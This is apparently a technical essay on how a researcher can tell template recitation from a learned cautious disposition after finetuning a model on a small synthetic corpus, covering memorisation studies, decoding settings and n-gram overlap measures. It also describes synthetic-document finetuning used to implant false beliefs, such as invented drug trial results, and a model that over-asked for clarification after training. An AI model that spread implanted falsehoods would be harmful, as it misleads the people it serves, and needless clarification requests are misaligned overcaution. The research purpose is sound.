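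She should also hold out a type of document. All six templates are short moral tales, and a seventh would have the same rhythm even if it repeated none of their sentences. A letter from an aunt or the minutes of a housing co-operative could recommend the same caution without sounding like them. If the loss drops for the seventh tale but not for the letter, the model has probably learned how the tales are written.

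Loss on any of these texts still measures wording, so a model could become more cautious while getting worse at predicting how an aunt writes. To reduce this problem, the researcher can give each held-out passage two endings of similar length and style, one cautious and one not, and record which ending the model assigns a higher probability. This small change to the validation set brings the measurement closer to the behaviour she cares about.

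### Slack and Al Moubayed on finetuning

The most systematic measurements of memorisation during finetuning are in Slack and Al Moubayed's *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025). They finetuned eight models from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, for up to eight epochs. Each run used at most 5,000 examples from one dataset, such as film reviews, medical abstracts, news articles with summaries, or instructions with responses. Some runs included the task instruction (instruction tuning) and others left it out (domain adaptation).

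After every epoch, the researchers gave the model the first 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a passage from a training example and let it continue by greedy decoding. They counted the example as memorised if the model produced the next 20 tokens exactly. The model memorised many new examples in the first few epochs, often well before it reached its best validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) or its best task score. The checkpoint with the best validation perplexity had therefore already memorised a good deal, especially after instruction tuning. These validation sets held real, separately written examples, which should make them more informative than sets of documents built from shared templates.

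Slack and Al Moubayed also found that partial matches with the true text gave early warning of memorisation. For each continuation, they calculated the share of runs of four, five and six tokens that matched the true text, in any order. An epoch before examples passed the exact test, they usually scored well above those the model never memorised. The gap was larger in larger models. They then tried stopping training as soon as the average score over the training set passed 20 out of 100, and compared this rule with two changes to the loss.

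| Share of training examples memorised | No measure taken | Stopping at a score of 20 | N-gram penalty | Goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 8.3% |

The penalty compares the finetuned model with the starting model, which has to run alongside it. For each n-gram g, it adds

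λ · [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]²

to the loss, where p and p₀ are the probabilities under the finetuned and the starting model, τ is a margin and λ sets the strength. An n-gram costs nothing until its probability has risen by more than the margin. Goldfish loss, an existing method, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss.

According to the abstract, the penalty reduces memorisation by up to 40 per cent. This figure is relative to early stopping, and it is reached in only a few cases, such as Mistral 7B on instruction data. Averaged over models, memorisation is only about a third lower with the penalty (5.45 per cent) than with early stopping (8.29 per cent). Compared with taking no measure at all, the penalty cuts memorisation by about 70 per cent. All the methods sacrificed some task performance, which ended on average 7.8 per cent below its best with early stopping and about 5 per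 cent below with either change to the loss.

The exact test would work badly on the invented corpus, because a continuation with a wrong name fails it, as the Solberg passage would. If the slot takes up four tokens in the middle of the 20 and the rest is right, the n-gram score is still about 50, because about half of the four- to six-token runs match. The n-gram score is therefore the better measure of recitation on templates, as well as an early warning.

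The stopping threshold is harder to transfer. Slack and Al Moubayed chose 20 because it worked on their datasets, where each example generally appeared once per epoch. In the templated corpus, each fixed text appears 50 times in the first epoch, and the model could pass 20 within a dozen updates. Stopping there might leave the researcher with a model that had neither memorised the templates nor become cautious. It makes more sense to save a copy of the model at that point, continue training, and compare the two models' behaviour later. Goldfish loss would probably do little to prevent memorisation if it chose the omitted tokens independently in each document, because a token left out of the loss in one copy would still be included in most of the other 49.

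When they sorted phrases from all the datasets by subject, they found that models memorised medical phrases, questions and names of entities most often, and financial text, news and reviews least often. They suggest that the first group is more templated and repetitive. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the repetition, and models memorised more from the summarisation datasets, which consist of news, than from the question-answering ones.

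### Kirchenbauer and colleagues on memorising and learning

Slack and Al Moubayed show when copying begins. Finding out what else a model learns in the meantime is easier with documents whose contents it cannot already know. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured outline of each, and turn every outline into news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They finetuned Llama and Gemma models on a mix in which these documents made up 5 per cent of each batch and ordinary web text the rest.

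They had also tried batches with 50 and 100 per cent fiction. Both appeared to produce only verbatim memorisation, with no period in which the model also got better at predicting held-out documents. They mention this only in a footnote explaining why they chose 5 per cent, so it is not a carefully measured result. But training on a templated corpus usually means putting nothing else in the batch, as in their 100 per cent condition.

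At 5 per cent, the validation loss followed a U-shape. It fell with the training loss at first, then rose as the models began to reproduce the last 50 tokens of training documents exactly. The useful part of the curve was roughly the first 500 updates, well under five epochs. The models still memorised the documents when training went on long enough, but the web text seems to have let them first learn something that generalised.

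In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, validation loss fell slightly further when the validation set contained new documents about events the model had seen in training than when it contained only unseen events. They also held out whole styles, such as all news articles, and training on the remaining styles improved answers to questions about the events nearly as much as training on all the styles. These divisions are good examples for a researcher's own validation sets, except for holding out individual documents, which worked here because GPT-4o had written each one separately.

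Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on about 66 of the outlines instead of the documents. The models memorised the outlines almost at once, with no visible period in which the validation loss also fell, and they improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. This happened even though the outlines list people, places and facts under headings, which might seem the easiest form to learn from. Because the set was small and made up a constant 5 per cent of each batch, the models went through it much faster than through the documents. The study did not separate the effect of this repetition from that of the uniform format. A templated corpus of only six texts has both problems.

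Their last experiment complicates these encouraging results. After training on two-thirds of the events, a model answered more questions correctly about those events, and it improved almost as much on questions about the other third, even though it could not have learned facts about events missing from its training data. Training on web text alone brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the fiction, perhaps because the model had learned which details are likely in GPT-4o's stories. Some details may also have been common to several events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from content and how much from style.

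Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. A model may prefer "keep the money in the bank" because the phrase sounds like the templates. The researcher can check for this with questions where caution is irrelevant, such as a choice between two savings accounts with identical terms, one described in phrases common in the templates and the other in plain words. If the model chooses the first account more often after training, some of the rise in her main score is probably due to style.

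### Settings that change the outcome

The number of epochs doesn't show how often the model has seen a template's wording, because that wording also repeats within each epoch. Templated datasets repeat so much that the researcher should measure memorisation and save checkpoints more than once per epoch.

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. While updates are small, doubling it has roughly the same effect as doubling the number of repetitions. Settings designed for large corpora can leave the learning rate too low in a short run. Apollo Research, which trains on about 9,600 long documents, increases the rate gradually over the first 300 updates. With the same setting, a run of 188 updates would end before the rate reached two-thirds of its intended maximum. If the model then memorised little, a researcher might mistakenly attribute this to the corpus rather than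 to the low learning rate.

A lower LoRA rank gives the model less room to store text. Xu and colleagues found that the fall in loss closely fitted the formula C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b, where r is the rank and ℓ is the length of the text. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on an invented phone book, it recalled 0.5 per cent of the numbers exactly at rank 1 and 59 per cent at rank 64. The phone book resembles the template slots in the invented corpus, which pair each name with an arbitrary job and city. The corpus's fixed text is only 600 distinct tokens of ordinary prose, so lowering the rank would probably stop the model from memorising the names long before it stopped it from memorising the templates.

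A low rank could also prevent the model from learning the disposition. Slocum and colleagues found that after one epoch on 40,000 documents, rank-1 training implanted false facts much less well than rank-64 training, although ten epochs largely made up the difference. A low rank therefore seems to slow both memorisation and learning of the disposition, and there is no evidence that it favours the disposition.

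Mixing in other text also addresses a different problem, where the trained behaviour can turn up everywhere. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model asked for clarification in nearly all of them, and after training it did so even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team attributes this to too many examples of the form "if X then Y", which teach a model to always do Y. Mixing in ordinary finetuning data helped a lot.

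All 300 documents in the invented corpus have the form "if there is a gamble, refuse it". Adding ordinary web text would give the model many examples that aren't about gambles, but few questions that call for a less cautious answer. Ordinary conversations, including some about harmless purchases such as bicycle bells, would be closer to what Google DeepMind used, and they might do more to keep the model from warning people against such purchases.

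### The disagreement over web text and markers

Slocum and colleagues measured this spillover for implanted facts. They trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had impressive trial results. The trained model mentioned Relyvrio far more often than the starting model did when answering distantly related questions, such as how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. The overemphasis also appeared in the model's internal activations on unrelated text.

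To reduce unwanted mentions of the drug Relyvrio, the researchers add one web document for every synthetic document and put the marker "<DOCTAG>" in front of each synthetic one. They leave the marker out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it but does learn that a document about Relyvrio is likely to follow it. Without the marker at test time, the model mentions the drug less. The combination worked better than web text alone and hardly weakened the belief. Training the model to predict the marker too weakened the belief, and keeping the marker but dropping the web text increased unwanted mentions.

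Apollo Research had the opposite problem. Its models could recall the implanted information when asked about it but did not use it while working on realistic tasks. To make the information surface more readily, Apollo removed the marker and, in some experiments, the web text as well. The most effective step was placing the actual test prompts in front of the training documents, but this badly damaged some models' ability to act as chat assistants, and Apollo has largely given it up.

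Both groups think the marker and the web text make a fact less prominent, but they disagree about whether that is desirable. Apollo's choice is reasonable for someone who needs a model to act on a fact during a test. It is less suitable for the researcher with the cautious model, who wants to know whether caution appears when no familiar text prompts it. Including test prompts in the training documents would make recitation and disposition almost impossible to tell apart. Even without them, a model that brings up its training documents everywhere will recite more.

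The marker could help her tell recitation from a learned disposition if she asks the same questions with and without it at test time. If the model recites the templates after the marker but chooses cautiously in its own words without it, she has some evidence that the caution doesn't depend on the templates. If the caution disappears when the marker is removed, she has reason to suspect recitation, though the marker may also have suppressed a real but weak tendency. This test is a proposal, and Slocum and colleagues' results come from 40,000 varied documents. With six templates, the opening words of a question may act as a marker by themselves.

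The right amount of web text to add to such a small corpus is also unknown. Slocum and colleagues' recipe uses equal parts, which would mean adding 36,000 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' mix, in which the corpus makes up 5 per cent, would require 684,000 per epoch. Both take little enough compute to try.

### A log for each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some point in training. For a run of this size, the researcher could save one before training starts, one after every ten updates in the first epoch, and one at the end of each later epoch. With LoRA, she only has to save the small added matrices. At each checkpoint she would record the following:

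| Measurement | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Loss on fixed tokens and on slot tokens, in training documents | Fixed tokens near zero mean that the model knows the templates; slot tokens well below 1 nat mean that it has stored individual documents |
| Loss on new slot values, held-out templates, held-out document types and web text | A rise on held-out templates while the loss on new slot values still falls is overfitting to the wording |
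| N-gram score and exact matches for 20-token greedy continuations | The score before training shows how much overlap is due to common phrases |
| Probability of the cautious and the incautious ending in held-out passages | A shift towards caution in text that doesn't resemble the templates |
| Template phrases in answers to unrelated questions | Any increase over the starting model |
| Score on the forty money questions, with the full text of every answer | Whether it rises with the n-gram score or with the preference for cautious endings |

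She should record separately whether the model can state the rule, since Google DeepMind's models, too, could list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. When the same team removed training examples with certain stock openings, the model used those openings less, but its score on the tested behaviour stayed about the same. A behavioural score can therefore miss a change in style, which is a reason to keep the answers as well as the scores.

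Suppose the score on the forty questions jumps between updates 10 and 20, just as the model becomes nearly certain of the templates' fixed tokens, while its preference for cautious endings in the aunt's letter doesn't change. The jump is then probably recitation. If the preference had started to shift before the model could continue a template, recitation would be a poor explanation, and that checkpoint would be worth testing further.

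## Choosing between greedy and sampled output

The score on the forty money questions depends on the decoding method as well as the model. With the same model and questions, every greedy answer can be a recitation while fewer than a third of the sampled answers are.

### One passage decoded in two ways

Suppose the finetuned model is asked the question about the food truck. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to the first token of "The right decision was to leave it well alone" and divides the other 0.60 among many other first tokens, none of which gets more than 0.05. If the answer starts with the template's first token, each of the next 25 fixed tokens, which run roughly to "may never arrive", has a probability of 0.99.

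Greedy decoding picks the opening token and then each of the 25 others, so it recites the passage every time. Sampling at temperature 1 recites it with probability

0.40 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.31,

or in about 31 per cent of answers. Another 9 per cent begin the passage and leave it partway, and 60 per cent begin in some other way.

Greedy output shows the model's most probable answer, but not how often the model gives it. If the opening token had a probability of only 0.06, the model would recite the passage in 5 per cent of sampled answers, and at 0.99 it would do so in 77 per cent. The greedy answer would be the same in each case.

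Greedy decoding can also miss a recitation. Suppose "It", as in "It depends on what you can afford to lose", has a probability of 0.41 as the first word, and the template's opening still has 0.40. The greedy answer contains no fixed text, but sampled answers contain the passage as often as before. The passage may even be the most probable complete answer, because the 0.41 is split among hundreds of possible continuations.

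Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a training text that Pythia 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, reproduced under sampling but not under greedy decoding. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of the text. At the 37th token of the continuation, the correct token was the second most probable. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token and never returned to the text, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens reproduced the next 50 tokens without error 16.2 per cent of the time.

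### How one template answers many questions

The template's opening token will have different probabilities after questions about a food truck, a racehorse and a cousin's café, perhaps 0.25 after one and 0.60 after another. Greedy decoding picks that token every time, as long as no other is more probable. After a few tokens, the model is also continuing from its own opening, and "The right decision was" is a much stronger cue for the template than the question was. Forty different questions can then get identical replies, which a grader might take for an unusually consistent trait.

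Greedy decoding can also hide one of the six templates if another has a more probable opening. If one template's opening has a probability of 0.40 and another's has 0.35, greedy decoding shows only the first. With sampling, the model would recite the second in about 27 per cent of answers, assuming that its later tokens are just as predictable. In a real model, the choice of opening would be spread over the first few tokens, since "The" also begins ordinary answers such as "The main risk is that you lose the money".

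Recited answers differ at the template's slots, where the model is least certain. If fifty names are about equally likely to fill a slot, greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, while sampling picks a different name in almost every answer and then continues with the fixed text. If the model instead fills the slot with the user's own venture, the context no longer matches any training document, and the model may stop reciting and continue in different wording. This last point is an inference from how the models work.

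Hayes and colleagues show the branching in Wikipedia entries that are almost as formulaic as templates. For a Polish village, Pythia 12B's greedy continuation matched the entry except that it placed the village south-west of a neighbouring town instead of east. For a Japanese handball player, it gave the year of his Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988, then repeated 1984 in the category line at the end. For a sea snail, it reproduced a stock warning about venom, then gave the next heading as "Description" instead of "Distribution". Sampling reproduced these entries correctly between 7 and 10 per cent of the time.

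### Temperature, top-p and the number of samples

The word "sampled" only partly describes a decoding method, which also depends on settings such as temperature and top-p. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that are already probable. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and draws only from that set.

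Both settings change the result of the worked example. The figures below assume that the other 0.60 is made up of twenty openings with a probability of 0.03 each, and that each later token has a single alternative:

| Decoding method | Answers that recite the passage |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 7% |
| Temperature 1 | 31% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 44% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 65% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 74% |
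| Temperature 0.5 | 90% |
| Greedy | 100% |

With top-p at 0.9, a recitation never breaks off once it has begun, because when one token has a probability of 0.99, no other token can be sampled. Researchers commonly combine this setting with a temperature of 0.7. A researcher who did so could report in good faith that she had sampled her answers, although the rate of recitation would be more than twice the rate at temperature 1.

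Sampling at temperature 1 without top-p is the best choice for measuring the model, since it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It occasionally draws a very improbable token, after which the answer may wander off topic. If the researcher's claim is about how a deployed assistant will behave, she should also test with the assistant's settings.

A researcher who samples the model's output needs several samples per question. If she draws one answer to each of forty questions and twelve are recitations, the model may recite every time on those twelve questions, or about 30 per cent of the time on all forty. In the first case, something in the wording of the twelve questions probably triggers the template, and she would want to find it. Ten samples per question would usually distinguish the two cases.

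### The chance of at least one recitation

If a single answer recites the passage with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent answers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.31, a single answer misses the recitation 69 per cent of the time, and nine answers are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If p is 0.01, this takes 299 answers. A question that produces no recitation in ten samples could still have a recitation rate of 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would produce ten answers without recitation about one time in twenty.

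Hayes and colleagues introduced the formula to the study of memorisation because the usual prefix-continuation test uses one greedy attempt and gives a yes-or-no result. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that n attempts reproduce it at least once is p or more. Their p is therefore a threshold for the whole set of attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the definition to models that don't generate text from left to right.

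A single pass through the model is enough to find the probability of a given text, without repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues take each token's probability from that pass, adjust it for the decoding settings, and multiply the results. They checked this against 1,000 generated continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia texts, and the two methods agreed.

The main results come from 10,000 emails in the training data of the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while sampling enough times extracted 9.04 per cent. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. The gap was also wider for phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data, which is a reason to expect a wide gap for text as repetitive as a template. The choice of method also changed how two models ranked, since Pythia 1B had a higher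 extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but a lower one at every number of samples.

With so many attempts, a model might produce some emails by chance. To check this, the model was tested on emails it had not trained on. The share of these emails that it had a 10 per cent chance of producing did not rise noticeably above zero until it was given more than 50,000 attempts.

Greedy decoding overstates how much copying a user would see in a few sampled answers. It took more than 17 samples from the 2.8-billion-parameter model before the share of emails with an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate.

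The researcher with the cautious model can use the one-pass calculation. She places a template's passage after each of her forty questions and calculates the probability that the model would answer with it, which takes 240 passes for all six templates. If the passage has slots, she can fill them with several values and average the probabilities of the fixed tokens. This method misses recitations that begin later in an answer, so she still needs to generate some answers.

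But her purpose differs from that of Hayes and colleagues. Someone trying to extract a credit card number needs to succeed only once, so the chance of at least one success is the right measure. She wants to know where the caution in a typical answer comes from, so she needs the rate of recitation per answer. A model that recites 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly recite at least once in 400 answers, but those few answers can't explain a high caution score.

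### Near-zero loss without much recitation

In the worked example, the template's opening was the most probable one. Near-zero training loss does not guarantee this, since *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models with such a loss rarely recited.

In a study of a process they call hyperfitting, researchers trained models for 20 epochs on 2,000 random 256-token passages from a fiction dataset. The models included TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes. They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and let it continue by greedy decoding. Hired annotators compared the results with how the original texts continued.

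Language models often fall into loops when they write long texts by greedy decoding, and hyperfitting largely prevented this. For texts of 256 tokens, it raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's greedy continuations that annotators judged at least as good as the original text from 25.6 to 42.9 per cent. Without hyperfitting, the model reached only 38.5 per cent with top-p sampling. TinyLlama's share rose from 4.9 to 34.3 per cent. Hyperfitting also made the models much worse at predicting unfamiliar text.

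Carlsson and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models' results came from copying well-written fiction. First, they generated another 1,000 texts per model and measured the longest run of tokens each text shared with the training passages. Fewer than 2 per cent of the texts contained a shared run longer than 10 tokens, although the longest runs in their main comparison reached 40. Second, they generated texts with a "citation blocker", which checks whether the last five tokens occur in the training data and, if so, prevents the model from continuing the copied sequence. With the blocker on, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 42.9 to 41.2 per cent, and TinyLlama's rose slightly.

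Low training loss alone does not show that a model's answers are recitations. A model can predict a training document well from the document's own preceding words and still rarely start such a document when prompted with different text.

Copying depended on the context. After training, 85 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations of fiction shared a run of more than five tokens with the training passages, up from 38 per cent before. For Wikipedia texts, the figure was 4 per cent both before and after. The smaller TinyLlama copied more in every setting, and its figure for Wikipedia texts rose from 11 to 45 per cent. Runs of six tokens can be common phrases, but the pattern suggests that questions resembling the training text, as all forty money questions do, will produce the most recitation.

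Carlsson and colleagues' data also differ from a templated corpus. Their models saw 2,000 different passages 20 times each, while the cautious model sees the same six texts 250 times each. No opening stood out among the 2,000 passages, so training gave their models no standard way to begin, whereas each template supplies one. The hyperfitting result removes an easy argument for recitation, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on six templates to avoid it.

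Carlsson and colleagues tried smaller training sets with the same number of updates. The generated texts remained varied until the training set was down to eight passages. They judged these runs by the type-token ratio, the share of distinct tokens in a text, which can't detect recitation because a well-written template would also score well.

Hyperfitting raised the average probability of Llama 3.1 8B's top token from 48 to 74 per cent, so sampling from a heavily trained model may give nearly the same answers as greedy decoding. Training the model on the same passages in a different order changed about 30 per cent of its top choices. Some of what greedy decoding shows therefore depends on the training order, so it would be worth training the cautious model two or three times with the documents shuffled.

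Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting merely has the effect of a lower temperature. They lowered the original TinyLlama's temperature to about 0.59 to make its predictions as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's. The original model's type-token ratio stayed at 0.40, while the hyperfitted model's reached 0.68. Changing the temperature never changes how a model ranks tokens, but the hyperfitted model's top choice differed from the original's in 43 per cent of cases. For the cautious model, the researcher should therefore compare the rank of each template's opening before and after training, since an opening that was already the starting model's top choice did not get that rank from finetuning.

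Li and colleagues also found the effect after training on AG News, a dataset of formulaic news texts that is closer to a templated corpus than fiction is. But they measured the effect there by lexical variety and similarity to human writing, which would not distinguish recited news from new text.

The citation blocker, which stops a model from continuing any run of five tokens from the corpus, could be useful for the cautious model too. If the model's advice stays cautious with the blocker on, its caution doesn't come only from verbatim recitation. This would be weak evidence of a disposition, because the model might still be paraphrasing the template.

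### What a model can recite and what it does recite

The difference between fiction and Wikipedia contexts raises the question of which prompts to use when measuring recitation. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) distinguish between a model's capability to reproduce training data when someone tries to extract it and its propensity to do so in ordinary use.

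Researchers tested two models with public pretraining data, Comma and a Danish model developed from it, on three sets of 100 prompts. The generic prompts were plausible requests in the general area of the training data. The specific prompts were inspired by the dataset but did not quote it. The prefix prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents. The researchers then searched the whole training corpus for matches with the models' outputs.

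The longest matching run in Comma's outputs averaged 28 tokens for generic prompts, 29 for specific ones and 50 for prefixes. In tests on Danish text, 7 per cent of the Danish model's outputs after a prefix occurred in full in the training data, compared with 1 per cent after specific prompts and none after generic ones.

To summarise such comparisons, they define a propensity score, which simplifies to

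f_ordinary / (f_ordinary + f_prefix),

where each f is a measure of memorisation under that kind of prompt. A score of 0.5 means that the model reproduces as much in ordinary use as when someone tries to extract the text. The score needs the underlying rates beside it. Comma reproduced training text in full after 2 per cent of both specific and prefix prompts, which gives 0.5, but so would 90 per cent of each.

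Barmina and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their propensity is the share of ordinary prompts whose greedy answer matches the training data. It doesn't measure how often the model would give that answer if the same prompt were sampled repeatedly. In the worked example, the model recites the template in 78 per cent of samples when the researcher supplies its opening token and in 31 per cent when she supplies only the question, which gives a score of 0.29. Under greedy decoding, both rates are 100 per cent and the score rises to 0.5.

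The low rates in ordinary use also don't predict the rates for a templated corpus, because Comma's training data contain more than 460 billion tokens and most of the documents have nothing to do with any given request. The forty money questions are more like the specific prompts, because they describe the same situation as the investment template. To measure propensity in ordinary use, the researcher also needs questions that someone who doesn't know the templates might ask.

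### What to report

A report on the cautious model should give the rate of recitation for each kind of prompt and each decoding method. If all forty questions behaved as in the worked example, the main table would be:

| Prompt | Greedy | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 of 40 | 31% | 74% |
| The question and the template's opening token | 40 of 40 | 78% | 100% |

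The researcher should add rows for questions unrelated to money and for the starting model. Below the table, she should state the number of samples per question, the maximum answer length and any other decoding settings. She should also report how many questions produced no recitations, some recitations or only recitations, since very different patterns can give the same average of 31 per cent. Ten answers to one question are less independent evidence about the model than answers to ten different questions, so she should report the number of questions as well as the number of answers. If she trained the model more than once, she should report each run separately.

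The caution score belongs in the same table, with a separate value for each decoding method. Pooling the answers would hide any difference between greedy and sampled scores, and that difference can help detect recitation.

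## Detecting recitation in the answers

To fill in a table like that, the researcher has to decide whether each answer is a recitation. Ten sampled answers to each of the forty questions make 400, and two people sorting them by eye would probably disagree about many. Since she has the corpus, she can search the answers for wording from the corpus instead.

### A procedure for measuring overlap

1. Change the corpus and the answers to lower case, delete the punctuation and split the text into words. In this procedure, a token is a word.
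2. List every run of eight words (8-gram) in the corpus, without letting a run cross from one document into the next.
3. For each answer, calculate the n-gram overlap, which is the share of its 8-grams that are on the list. Also find the longest run of words that it shares with any one document.
4. Replace slot values with labels such as NAME and SUM in the corpus and the answers, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
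5. Cut from the shared runs any stretch of five or more words that also occurs in the question. Ignore what remains of a run if it is shorter than eight words.
6. Apply steps 1 to 5 to the starting model's answers to the same questions, generated with the same decoding settings.
7. Find the run length that only 1 per cent of the starting model's answers exceed. Count an answer from the finetuned model as a recitation if its longest run exceeds that length.
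8. Read about fifty answers by hand, beside the training passages they match best.

The closest published procedure comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of copyrighted books by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). They finetuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then measured how much of 81 books the models reproduced. Their algorithm finds runs of matching words, removes whatever the prompt already contained, keeps the remaining pieces that are long enough, and calculates what share of a book the outputs cover. The researcher with the cautious model instead needs the share of an answer that comes from the corpus.

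The same study shows why the first step matters: a single changed comma can hide a long copy from an exact search. The researchers searched two very large collections of web text for the longest passages that their models had reproduced. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were missing from both collections when case and punctuation had to match, but only about 13 per cent were missing when the researchers ignored case and punctuation.

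### A worked case

Suppose that the finetuned model answers a question about a cousin's café as follows:

> Leave it, since any certain gain is worth more than a larger gain that may never arrive, and nobody should risk money they would miss. Marta Oliveira put the money in a savings account instead and slept better for it.

The answer has 40 words and therefore 33 8-grams. The first four words are the model's own, and the other 36 appear in Marta Oliveira's document as one unbroken run. Those 36 words contain 29 8-grams, so the overlap is 29 out of 33, or 88 per cent.

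Now suppose the model writes "Ingrid Solberg", a name that appears in no training document, and leaves everything else unchanged. The new name splits the run into pieces of 21 and 13 words, which contain 14 and six 8-grams respectively. The nine 8-grams that include part of the name no longer match. The overlap falls to 61 per cent, although the model has copied just as much of the template.

If the label NAME replaces the two-word name in both texts, the answer has 39 tokens and 32 8-grams. The shared run is 35 tokens long and contains 28 of those 8-grams.

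| Answer and method | 8-grams found in the corpus | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta Oliveira", exact matching | 29 of 33 (88%) | 36 |
| "Ingrid Solberg", exact matching | 20 of 33 (61%) | 21 |
| "Ingrid Solberg", slots masked | 28 of 32 (88%) | 35 |

Exact matching can fail completely where the slots are closer together. "Ingrid Solberg, a dentist from Bergen, wondered whether to put 12,000 kroner into a racehorse" has 15 words and eight 8-grams. None of them occurs in the corpus, because the longest piece of fixed text, "wondered whether to put", is only four words. With the slots masked, the sentence has 12 tokens, and all five of its 8-grams match.

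Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, give a real example of this undercounting. They generated text from OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, and compared it with the examples used to finetune it. One generated maths problem had the same question, answer and working as a training example, but four of its five multiple-choice options, which act like slots in a template, had different numbers. The two texts scored 0.70 on a character-by-character measure of similarity, well below 0.9, a common threshold for memorisation.

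### How to mask, trim and set the threshold

Someone who filled the template slots herself can easily mask the corpus, but the answers are harder to mask because they may contain names, such as Ingrid Solberg, that are on none of her lists. One solution is to cut each template at its slots and search the answer for the pieces of fixed text in their original order, allowing up to six words between consecutive pieces. The words in each gap are then replaced with that slot's label. If a language model wrote the corpus and there are no templates, a program that recognises names, places and numbers can do some of the masking, though it would miss a venture such as "a friend's chain of coffee bars".

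Labels also create false matches, because a phrase such as "NAME, a JOB from CITY" fits many unrelated biographical notes. A sensible rule is to count a masked 8-gram only if at least five of its eight tokens are fixed text. Every 8-gram in the racehorse sentence meets this condition.

Trimming for the question (step 5) keeps the model from scoring high by repeating the user's words. If the user had asked whether "a certain gain is worth more than a larger gain", the question would contain nine words of the copied run in the café answer, and trimming them would shorten the run from 36 words to 27. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* needed this step because plot summaries often contained exact phrases from the books. It recommends cutting only shared stretches of at least five words, since a lower limit would discard most of the output.

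The longest copied run is a better basis than the overlap percentage for deciding whether an answer contains a recitation. In a 300-word answer, a copied run of 36 words accounts for only 29 of 293 8-grams, or 10 per cent, but it is as much a recitation as it would be in a shorter answer. The percentage shows how much of the answer is copied.

The minimum length for a matching run to count as recitation depends on how much the starting model's answers already overlap with the training text. In the book study, matching runs of five words or more in GPT-4o's outputs covered an average of 7.36 per cent of each book before finetuning, and the longest single match was 26 words. Conversations about savings probably contain stock phrases too. Suppose that only four of the starting model's 400 answers share a run of eight words or more with the masked corpus. The researcher would then count any run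 of that length as recitation and expect about four false alarms in 400 answers.

That expectation could be too low, because finetuning may have made the model talk about savings accounts more often without making it copy anything. We can check this by comparing the finetuned model's answers with templates held out of training. If the answers share runs of 35 words with the six training templates but never more than seven with the held-out ones, the subject alone can't explain the long runs.

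For the last step, the fifty answers should include some just above the threshold, some just below it and some drawn at random. The person reading them shouldn't know how cautious the grader judged each answer to be. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold similarly, by reading randomly chosen pairs at different levels of similarity. They acknowledge that the choice affects the memorisation rate they report, so the researcher should say how many recitations she would have found with a threshold a few words higher or lower.

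### Signs that need no string match

Other signs of recitation are visible without searching the corpus, so they are a useful check on the search and sometimes a substitute for it.

The most direct sign of recitation is the same sentence appearing in answers to different questions. The researcher can count how many of the forty questions each 8-gram appears under. The starting model will have stock replies too, perhaps telling everyone to consult a financial adviser, so she needs to do the same count on its answers for comparison.

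A recited answer may also ignore the question. To measure this, she can give an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) one answer and four of the forty questions, and ask which question it answers. The judge should nearly always be right if the answer addresses a particular food truck, but only about a quarter of the time, by guessing, if it is a bare recitation. A model that inserts the user's own venture into the template would also pass this test, so a good result doesn't rule out recitation.

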